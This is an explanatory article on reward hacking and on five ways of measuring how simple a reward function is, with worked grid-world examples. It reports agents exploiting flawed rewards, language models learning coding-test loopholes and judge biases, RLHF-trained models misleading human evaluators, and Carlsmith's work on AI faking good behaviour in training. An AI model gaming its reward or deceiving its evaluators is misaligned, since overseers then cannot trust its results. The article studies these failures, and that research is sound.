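# What "simple reward function" means and why the measures disagree

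## Reward functions, proxies and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated house, or a conversation with a user. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, and training adjusts the agent to make those numbers larger. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat champions at Go, and they now use it to turn language models into assistants and coding agents.

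The reward an agent earns may not match what the designers wanted. Researchers disagree on whether a simple reward function makes a mismatch more or less likely.

### Policies and returns

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a household robot in a house with three rooms, where a policy is a list of the rooms the robot cleans. If the reward is 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a return, or total reward, of 1 + 3 = 4.

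Most environments involve chance, so one policy can bring different returns on different runs. If the robot's battery dies half the time before it gets to the kitchen, the same plan brings 4 on a good day and 1 on a bad one, or 2.5 on average. This average is the expected return, J(π), and it is what training tries to make as large as possible. In longer tasks designers usually count later rewards for somewhat less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

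J(π) = the average over runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. J puts all the policies in an order, from worst to best. Swap in a different reward function and the order may change, even though the robot and the house are the same as before.

### Why designers train on a stand-in

The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designers want. Hardly anyone has it in full. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its true reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else, much of it hard to measure, and weigh these against each other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems operate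 with objectives that are partly wrong.

Designers instead use a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward during training. Some write it by hand. Others collect people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, fit a neural network called a reward model to those judgements, and use the model's output as the reward.

Sometimes designers know exactly what they want but can't train an agent on it. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win. But *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, explains that agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore tend to train on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters, collecting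 gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known exploit of a proxy in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

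Dharna and colleagues draw a lesson about the environment from this story, which is usually told as one about a bad score. With the targets in slightly different places, or no lagoon, the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle. They give a similar example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units can regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of finishing the enemy off. In both games the reward went wrong because something in the environment replenished itself. A claim that some kind of reward is safe or unsafe is therefore always partly a claim about where the agent will be acting.

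### Hackable pairs

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal test for when it is possible at all. Take two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, in a given environment and with a given set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

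In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In the boat race, a policy that circles the lagoon scores higher than one that finishes the course, even though the designers wanted the boat to finish.

In the cleaning robot example, let the true reward be 1 for each clean room, and let the proxy be 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The first robot does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward, so even this simple pair is hackable.

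Now let the proxy pay for the attic and the bedroom, and still nothing for the kitchen. It is still incomplete, but no two cleaning plans come out in opposite order any more. A plan that does worse on the proxy has skipped at least one paid room, and the kitchen can make up for one skipped room but can't put the plan ahead. This safety is fragile. It depends on a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Compare a robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else with one that always cleans the kitchen and gets to the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, the true reward 1 and 1.9, and the pair is hackable again. (Skalse and colleagues prove general theorems about this, and about when one reward counts as a safe "simplification" of another.)

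The paper that proposes this test describes it as arguably too strict. The test treats the two rewards alike, so a proxy fails even if the only policies it misjudges are excellent ones that training would never have found. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable pair also doesn't guarantee hacking. The paper cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for nine settings and trained agents on them; hacking occurred in five.

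Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a definition that starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Their example is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, which is reasonable so long as people drive the way they usually do. The definition also excludes the case of training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward. This would lower the true reward, but nobody would say that the agent had hacked a proxy, because it never had a reasonable one.

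### Four meanings of "exploitable"

Exploitability loosely means how much, and how easily, optimising a proxy can lower the true reward. This definition already combines two different things, and in practice people use the word in at least four ways.

Sometimes calling a reward exploitable means only that some bad policy scores well under it. The hackable pair makes this precise as a yes-or-no property. Skalse and colleagues think the answer for learned rewards is almost certainly yes, so the property is poorly suited to comparing one reward with another.

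Sometimes they mean that the loss is large. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a hackable pair leaves open whether the agent's eventual policy does good or harm, let alone how much. They suggest a scale with two marks on it, both in units of true reward. The baseline value V∅ is what the designers would get if they never deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events with no relation to their preferences. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

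V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅,

that is, if the agent has dragged things at least a fraction η of the way down from the first mark to the second. In a small grid world that they work out in full, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent would have to end up at 3.9 or below to be half-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase is below the baseline, but only just. Most of the hacks on record are like the vase. In their paper on consequentialist objectives Marklund and colleagues call most published examples benign, and their worry is about what the same kind of error costs once agents are far more capable.

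A third group of researchers studies how readily models learn to exploit the flaw during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded 325 training runs. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks. Runs from the same starting model reached this threshold at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. A model that hacked more before training could even take longer to reach it. By reordering the same problems, they found schedules under which models trained for 96.6 percent longer before reaching the threshold.

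Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide ease of finding further, into how soon training finds a hack and how fast the hack then spreads. Their reward came from a judge, a language model that scores answers against written criteria. They planted a flaw in this reward by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. They tested eight combinations of feature and task. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six of them and never began in the other two. The model tended to start exploiting a feature sooner if it happened to accompany good answers early in training. Once found, the fixed format spread most slowly, plausibly because the model could produce it only 66 percent of the time even when asked outright, against 95 percent or more for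 the other features. Wang and colleagues use "exploitability" only for this speed of spread, a narrower meaning than most people give it.

How often a model takes shortcuts also depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard tasks with harder versions that offer exactly the same shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from late 2025, never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, but took one 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time, respectively, on the harder ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rewards may still be flawed even if newer models exploit them less often.

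Finally, "exploitable" can mean that people fail to notice the exploit. Anyone watching the burning boat can see that it isn't racing well. A simulated robot claw, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, was harder to judge. People compared video clips of the claw and picked the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object, and their choices supplied the reward. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Text has no such easy cue, and in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged a model's answers more often after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming.

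### Are simpler rewards more or less exploitable?

Both answers have some intuitive appeal, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), contains the basic idea behind each. Rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or answer checkers for mathematics, have a reputation for being hard to hack because a program determines whether the answer passes. But these checks cover only the final answer, not how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning can get the same reward as a proof.

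Some argue that simpler rewards are harder to exploit, because every extra component could be wrong in a way that an agent learns to exploit. Others think simplicity makes exploitation easier, since an agent can sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out without lowering its score.

The boat race fits either view. Someone from the second camp would say that the score lacked a term for finishing, and would add one. Someone from the first would throw out the targets and pay only for finishing, which leaves nothing to collect in the lagoon, though it may also leave a beginner with as little to learn from as the NetHack agents would have had. Both would be right to call the original score "simple" in some sense, and the word has at least five:

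- Number of terms: how many separate components the formula adds or combines.
- Description length: the number of bits in the shortest program, in a stated language, that computes the reward.
- Sparsity: having few non-zero entries, whether these are feature weights, rewarded states or moments of payment.
- Capacity: how many different patterns a whole class of functions can fit, where the designer picks the reward from that class.
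- Readability: how well a person can predict, explain or correct the reward by reading it.

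## Five measures of simplicity and how each is computed

Four of these measures describe a single reward function. The fifth, capacity, describes the class of functions from which the reward is chosen, so two rewards from the same class have the same capacity. The measures also differ in how hard they are to compute. Counting terms is easy, measuring readability requires an experiment with people, and description length can't be computed exactly.

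### Number of terms

Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures one feature of the agent's behaviour, such as its speed, and the weight w in front of it sets how much that feature counts. There are k terms.

When roboticists call a reward simple, they usually mean that it has few terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, write that rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20 or more terms, which makes the weights hard to tune and the training brittle. Their own reward for walking has fewer than ten, and they add a term only when they find they need it. The robot gains reward for following a commanded speed and direction, lifting its feet properly and staying up, and loses reward for extreme poses, crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky movement. Some recent work still uses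 long rewards. The one in *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains robots of many different shapes to walk, has 23 terms, 19 of them penalties.

For language models the current example is the rubric reward. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, and a judge marks each one as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward for an answer as

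r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps r between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of their questions in medicine and science. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they word as something the answer avoids. Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9. An answer that fails only the important criterion gets 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An answer that fails only the essential one gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

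The formula in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allows negative weights, for things an answer should not do:

r = [Σ over positive weights of w·c + Σ over negative weights of |w|·(1 − c)] / Σ|w|

Under this formula, the criterion "recommends a dangerous dose", with a weight of −2, adds 2 to the numerator whenever the answer does not recommend one. The criterion "avoids recommending a dangerous dose", with a weight of +2, does the same, so the choice of wording changes neither the score nor the number of terms.

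Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion (k = 1). By this measure, an answer checker for mathematics is as simple as a reward can be. The training prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) have 7.44 criteria each on average.

The number of terms in a reward depends on what is counted as one term. "Names the right drug and the right dose" can be one criterion or two, and splitting it gives a half-right answer partial credit. In the best-performing variant tested by Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score from 1 to 10. If the rubric has twenty criteria, that reward has one term or twenty, depending on whether one counts scores or criteria.

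Terms also differ in how much work it takes to evaluate them, but each counts as one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check, by extracting something from the answer and matching it against a known target, from "fuzzy" criteria that need a language model to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing.

Some of what determines the reward is outside the sum, so k doesn't capture it. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a single confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. *Shape Your Body* raises any negative total to zero before adding a final bonus for staying alive. Seo and colleagues end the episode when the robot's torso touches the ground, which cuts off all further reward and surely discourages falling as much as a penalty would.

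### Description length

Theorists know description length as Kolmogorov complexity and write it, in bits, as

K_L(R) = the smallest length |p| of any program p, in language L, that computes R

Suppose a world has 1,024 numbered states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. If only state 700 has reward 1, the program that computes the reward must contain the number 700, which takes 10 bits, plus some fixed instructions. If every even-numbered state has reward 1, the program needs only that rule. If a coin toss sets each state's reward, the program almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole table of rewards. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

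In practice, one can only find an upper bound on K. If a program computes the reward, K is at most the length of that program. Showing that K is no smaller would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that keep running when no one can tell whether they will ever stop. Researchers who want a number therefore use a practical substitute, such as the compressed size of the data.

The value of K also depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M there is a constant c such that, for every R,

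|K_L(R) − K_M(R)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for M written in L. Putting this interpreter in front of any M program gives an L program that does the same thing and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on R.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, relies on this theorem and calls K "an excellent universal complexity measure". The definition scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, each weighted by 2 to the power −K, so an environment whose shortest program is one bit longer counts half as much. The rewards are part of the environment, so K measures the complexity of the reward and the world together.

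The constant c is a problem when measuring the simplicity of a reward function on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that c can be arbitrarily large, and that one could design a language in which a favourite object has the code "0" and everything else is extremely long. The theorem is most useful for objects much longer than the interpreter, but hand-written rewards are short. If one reward takes 200 bits, another takes 300, and the interpreter takes several thousand, the theorem does not rule out their order reversing in a different language.

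The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same worry in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He discusses a measure he calls "re-writing simplicity", based on an idea from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. To compute it, one translates what a neural network's weights do into a language such as Python and measures the length of the code. Computer scientists often dismiss the choice of language because it adds only a constant to the length, but Carlsmith says it isn't clear when such constants matter. He also doesn't assume "simplicity realism", his term for the view that there is one objective simplicity which all the measures track imperfectly.

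Hubinger's idea concerns trained models, but one could also apply it to a reward model by asking how long a Python program would have to be to give the same scores. Carlsmith notes that people who talk this way usually assume the network is doing something more abstract than its own arithmetic, since otherwise the program would only copy that arithmetic. This assumption may or may not hold for a reward model fitted to thousands of human judgements.

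Soares objects to a different part of the definition in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. K looks only at the shortest program, and Soares would count all of them:

K_sum(R) = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that computes R)

Under K_sum, two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program, so it can disagree with K. Suppose one function has a single 4-bit program and another has three 5-bit programs. The first is simpler by K, at 4 bits against 5, but the second is simpler by K_sum, because its sum is 3/32 and the first function's is 1/16. The reason for counting every program is that programmers have to make arbitrary choices. Code that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin somewhere, and Soares doesn't think this makes the code more complicated in the way that an extra rule would. The same goes for a reward based on a robot's distance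 from its charging dock, since the zero point of the map could be anywhere.

K and K_sum differ by at most a constant that depends on the language, a point Soares added to the post after readers raised it. Switching between them can therefore reverse the order of two rewards only if their values of K are within that constant of each other.

Description length also barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite, because adding a minus sign turns a program for R into a program for −R. Armstrong and Mindermann build on this. They ask whether an observer could work out what a person wants by finding the shortest explanation of the person's behaviour, where an explanation is a reward plus a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into actions. Maximising R and minimising −R produce the same behaviour, and the two explanations have nearly the same length. Some useless explanations are likely to be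 shorter than the right one, such as a reward of zero everywhere paired with a planner that lists what the person does. Preferring short explanations therefore doesn't lead the observer to the right reward, and may lead away from it.

K also excludes the program's running time and any outside code it uses. Soares mentions that code for a scene gets shorter if it follows the conventions of the surrounding library. A reward function that asks a large language model to mark an answer out of ten might fit on one line, but its description length depends almost entirely on whether the language model counts as part of the program.

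### Sparsity

A sparse object consists mostly of zeros. Mathematicians write ‖x‖₀ for the number of non-zero entries in a list x. For a reward function, x could be any of at least three lists.

Sparsity can be measured in the weights, the table of rewards or the timing of rewards within an episode. For weights, the measure is ‖w‖₀, the number that are non-zero. If a designer starts with 50 candidate features and ends up with three non-zero weights, ‖w‖₀ is 3, whatever the size of the weights. For the table of rewards, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) counts the states in which at least one action earns a non-zero reward. For timing, the measure is the number of moments in an episode at which the agent receives a reward. Many tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches a goal, solves a problem or wins a game, and engineers who complain about "sparse rewards"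 usually mean this. The three counts can disagree. A rubric reward is sparse in time, because the judge gives a single score once the answer is finished, but nearly every possible answer may get a score above zero.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sparsity as their measure of simplicity. They want to tell whether a policy pursues a goal, but a sufficiently contorted reward function can make almost any behaviour look goal-directed. They therefore give more credit to policies that do well under simple rewards. They chose sparsity because they consider it much simpler to specify rewards for a few states or transitions (moves from one state to another) than for all of them.

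To generate a sparse reward in a world with N transitions, they choose a number k, pick k transitions at random, give each a random reward between −1 and 1, and leave the rest at zero. They then find a policy that is optimal or close to it. To generate a dense reward, they fill in all N transitions. One of their scores for a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward)

so a policy scores high if it turns up more often as the answer to a sparse reward than as the answer to a dense one. In a footnote they mention that one could draw rewards from some other distribution that favours simple functions.

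A sparse reward table usually has a short description, because a program for it only has to list the non-zero entries. If ten of 1,024 entries are non-zero, identifying them takes about 78 bits and storing their values at 8 bits each takes another 80. The total is roughly 160 bits, compared with 8,192 for the full table. But a reward with a short description isn't always sparse, and the reward for even-numbered states is an example.

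Xu and Rivera also test their idea on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, where it is impossible to list all the transitions. They fine-tune copies of the model on mathematics problems and vary how much of each text counts towards the training loss: one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word), ten tokens, or all of them. They train a classifier to distinguish the one-token copies from the all-token copies by their internal activations. On models trained on a different set of problems, it correctly places the ten-token copies between the other two. This suggests that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. But sparsity here means that few tokens count towards the loss, rather than that few transitions are rewarded, and Xu and Rivera say that they are using a more general notion.

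Devidze treats sparsity as a trade-off against informativeness, meaning how much the reward helps the agent learn quickly. Suppose an agent in a long corridor earns 10 for stepping out at the right-hand end, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the agent is three cells short of the last one, a step to the right is correct, but neither a right nor a left step earns anything immediately. The agent would see a difference only by looking three steps further ahead. Over the long run, a step to the right is worth 8.57 and a step to the left 7.74, a gap of 0.84.

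A well-known technique, potential-based reward shaping, moves this gap to the present. It replaces the reward with

R′ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and V the best return available from each under the original reward. In the corridor, a step to the right now pays 0 and a step to the left pays −0.84 on the spot. The best policies are the same as before, and the agent no longer has to look ahead at all. However, a table with one non-zero entry has become a table with non-zero entries nearly everywhere.

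Devidze's method looks for rewards in between. For each state, each wrong action and each of several horizons h, let δₕ be how much more the right action earns than the wrong one when rewards stop counting after h further steps, and let δ* be the full long-run gap under the original reward. One of the versions of informativeness in the thesis is the sum of

−max(0, δ* − δₕ)

over all of these. It is zero if the full gap is visible at every horizon, as it is under the shaped reward, and negative otherwise. The designer then sets a budget B and looks for the most informative reward that is non-zero in at most B states besides the goal. The new reward also has to be safe in one respect: any policy that is optimal under it must have been optimal under the original reward. The algorithm adds one state at a time. At each round it tries every remaining state, works out the best reward values for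 the enlarged set, and keeps the state that helps most. In a test world of 49 cells, Devidze sets B at 5.

Devidze wants sparse rewards because they should be easier for people to understand, and acknowledges that sparseness is a proxy for this. The proxy is loose because a person may find one rule that covers every state easier to understand than five isolated numbers.

‖R‖₀ also depends partly on how someone chose to write the reward down, because zero has no special standing among rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann recall the standard result that adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, as long as the agent can't make the episode longer or shorter. If a table gives a reward of 10 in one state and 0 in all the others, adding 1 to every entry raises the count of non-zero entries from one to all of them, but the best policy stays the same.

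### Capacity

Capacity measures how many different patterns of good and bad a reward function of a given form could produce as its weights vary. For example, a designer might choose a weighted sum of ten features as the form and leave the weights to be learned from data.

The classic version is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Each reward function is treated as a rule that labels a state "yes" if its reward is above zero and "no" otherwise. A class of functions *shatters* a set of states if, for every way of labelling those states yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

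Affine functions of one feature, R = b + wx, can shatter two states. Whatever labels one gives to x = 1 and x = 2, some straight line is above zero where the label is yes and below it where the label is no. With a third state at x = 3 this fails for the labels yes, no, yes, because a straight line can't go down through zero and come back up. The VC dimension is therefore 2. For affine functions of d features it is d + 1. If the designer instead uses a free table, with a separate reward for each of n states, every labelling is possible and the VC dimension is n. (For rewards as numbers, without the cut at zero, statisticians use a close relative, the pseudo-dimension, which gives the same two answers.)

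With ten features and 1,000 states, affine rewards have VC dimension 11, and free tables, which give each state its own reward, have VC dimension 1,000. If people rate 11 suitably varied states, those ratings determine all the weights of the affine reward, and therefore the reward of every other state. In a free table, the same ratings determine 11 entries and leave 989 unknown. In general, the amount of data needed to pick a good function from a class grows roughly in proportion to the class's VC dimension.

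For neural networks such as reward models, researchers usually report the number of parameters instead. This number equals the VC dimension in both examples above, since an affine function of d features has d + 1 parameters and a table over n states has n. The two are not equal in general. The class of functions sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can fit any labels on a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set. Ordinary networks have a finite VC dimension, but it depends on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters.

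Carlsmith also uses parameters, but to measure a single function. His "parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, and he prefers it to re-writing simplicity because it doesn't involve an arbitrary choice of language. He gives a rough calculation for concepts such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts of that complexity, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. By this measure, even a reward function that refers to honesty might take up a fairly small part of a large network. He leaves open how to measure this in a real network.

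Capacity is silent about which function training picks. A free table over a million states has a capacity of a million even if every entry in it is zero. Large networks may lean towards simple functions anyway. Carlsmith cites experiments, reported by Mingard, in which networks with random weights computed simple functions more often than complicated ones, with simplicity measured by how well the function's outputs compress. There is also a theoretical result, the Levin bound, which in Carlsmith's summary limits the probability that random parameters will compute a function f:

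P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + a constant)

Carlsmith suspects that this is close to trivial, since it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters, and in *Scheming AIs* he puts more weight on the experiments. If the experimental results carry over to reward models, a reward model with billions of parameters could still compute a function with a short description.

### Readability

Readability is how well a person can predict, explain or correct a reward by reading it. To test prediction, the tester shows people the reward and two examples of behaviour, asks which example scores higher, and records the share of right answers. Guessing would give 50 percent. To test explanation, the tester shows people one example with its score and asks which features of the behaviour produced that score. The tester can then change those features and see whether the score changes as people expected. To test correction,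 the tester plants a fault in the reward and records how many people find and fix it, and how long they take.

Papers on reward design tend to base claims of readability on the reward's form, without a test of this kind. Devidze describes interpretability as how easily people can understand and diagnose a reward, but measures it by counting rewarded states. Supporters of rubrics point out that the criteria are in plain language. Gunjal and colleagues consider a weighted sum over separate criteria more interpretable than one overall score from the judge, though harder to tune. *Autorubric* describes rubric rewards as interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable", unlike rewards from a program's checks. A reader of a rubric may find it easy to explain a low score once the judge has marked each criterion, but still be bad at predicting those marks.

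The result also depends on who is reading. A doctor and a patient won't do equally well with a rubric for medical answers, and a page of Python is readable only to people who know Python. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, observe that even an everyday criterion like "helpfulness" depends on what the particular user needs. They cite work in which scores on such criteria agreed only moderately with the human consensus, with a Kendall's tau of 0.3 to 0.4, even after the researchers had added descriptions of each level of quality. If there are no ties, the two rankings put 65 to 70 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

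"Respectful" is harder still, because Japanese and Korean have grammatical forms for politeness that English lacks, and the right form depends on who is speaking to whom. Language models used as judges have a similar problem. Shan and Shao report that the models' verdicts are not very consistent across languages, with a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.3.

More specific wording makes criteria easier to apply. In one system that the survey covers, training replaced criteria such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with ones such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". Almost anyone can apply the second, but it is useful for only one problem.

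A criterion can also change its meaning while its wording stays the same. "Factual accuracy" separates good answers from bad ones in a different way once a model gets most facts right, and in some systems the judge is itself being trained. Shan and Shao suggest tracking this with a fixed set of answers that the judge scores again at intervals:

drift at step t = 1 − the correlation between the scores at step t and the scores at the start

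Reportedly, nobody has validated this measure yet. It would at least show when a person's reading of the rubric no longer matches what the judge rewards, even if that reading was good at the start of training.

Even a perfect score on all three tests would not guarantee that people could predict the agent's behavior, because the tests cover only the reward. Anyone could have understood the scoring rule in the boat race, but they would also have needed to know about the lagoon to predict that the boat would circle.

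## Why the measures rank the same rewards differently

Suppose a robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid of cells, and a designer is choosing between six reward functions for it.

- Goal cell: the robot earns 1 in one chosen cell and nothing anywhere else.
- Chessboard: the robot earns 1 on every black cell, as if the grid were a chessboard.
- Random table: a coin toss for each cell decides whether it pays 1 or 0.
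- Hash pattern: the cells pay 1 or 0 with no visible pattern, but a program generates the values. It feeds the cell's number and a 32-bit seed into a hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, and uses one bit of the output.
- Weighted sum: the reward adds up twelve features of the cell, such as its distance from the charging dock, with an 8-bit weight for each.
- Judge: a language model with seven billion parameters reads a description of the cell and the instruction "Rate this cell from 0 to 10 as a place for a robot to wait."

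| Reward | Terms | Description length | Cells with non-zero reward | Capacity (and the class) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal cell | 1 | 6.6 bits | 1 | 1 (any single cell) | High |
| Chessboard | 1 | 1 bit | 50 | 1 (either colour) | High |
| Random table | About 50, or 1 lookup | About 100 bits | About 50 | 100 (any 0/1 table) | Easy to look up, hard to correct |
| Hash pattern | 1 | 32 bits, plus the hash function | About 50 | At most 32 (any seed) | Low |
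| Weighted sum | 12 | 96 bits, plus the features | Up to 100 | 12 (any weights) | High for each term, lower for the total |
| Judge | 1 | About 470 bits, plus the judge | Up to 100 | Unknown, at most 100 (any instruction) | High for the instruction, low for the scores |

The description lengths leave out the fixed instructions that any such program needs. The readability entries are guesses, not test results.

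### Where the order reverses

The goal cell is the simplest of the six by sparsity, but the chessboard has a shorter description. The number of non-zero entries doesn't depend on whether they form a pattern, but a program can use a pattern to shorten the description. The gap widens in bigger worlds. With a million cells, the goal cell takes about 20 bits to specify, while the chessboard still takes one bit, even though half a million of its cells give a reward.

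You can't tell the random table from the hash pattern by looking at a map of the grid. The hash pattern can still have a shorter description, because a program can rebuild it from the seed and the hash function. On a grid of only 100 cells, it is clearly shorter if the language has a hash function built in. Otherwise, even a modest hash function takes a few hundred bits to write out, and a program could list the 100 values instead. In a large world, the hash pattern is clearly shorter in either case. For a million cells, the random table takes about a million bits, while the hash pattern takes hardly more than it does for 100.

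Readability ranks these two in the opposite order. People given the random table can look up any cell, so they would do well on a test of prediction, but people given the hash pattern's code and seed would have to run the program. Neither group would have any hope of correcting a fault. A random table has no rule for a wrong entry to break, whereas one flipped cell on the chessboard stands out.

The judge has one term and the weighted sum has twelve, so the judge is simpler by number of terms. Description length reverses the order if it includes the judge's parameters. The instruction takes about 470 bits at eight bits a character, but seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take 112 billion bits.

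### Which kinds of simplicity imply others

A simple count limits how long the description of a sparse reward can be. To describe a 0/1 reward with k paying cells out of n, one can number all the possible choices of k cells and give the number of the right one. There are

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

choices, so this takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. The program also needs the value of k, which takes about log₂(n + 1) bits, and a fixed amount of decoding code, c:

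K(R) ≤ log₂ C(n, k) + log₂(n + 1) + c

Identifying which k of 100 cells are rewarded takes log₂ C(100, k) bits, which is 6.6 bits for one cell, 26.2 for five, 44.0 for ten and 96.3 for fifty. Recording k takes another 6.7 bits. For fifty cells the total is 103 bits, more than the 100 bits of a plain table, so this method saves nothing. If the cells have different rewards, recording each amount takes additional bits.

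A reward function can have a short description without being sparse, and this is true of more than regular patterns like the chessboard. Choosing which 90 of 100 cells to reward is the same as choosing which 10 to leave unrewarded, so C(100, 90) equals C(100, 10). A function that rewards almost every cell therefore has as short a description as one that rewards almost none. This matters for tests such as the one by Xu and Rivera, who look for signs of a goal by drawing sparse reward functions at random. Their draw would almost never produce the chessboard, whereas a draw that favoured short programs would produce it often.

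Low capacity also limits part of the description length. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension 12 can produce at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ yes-or-no patterns on 100 cells. Once a program contains the class, about 50 bits are enough to pick out one of those patterns, half the 100 that a free table needs. But the program must also contain the twelve features, which can be any length.

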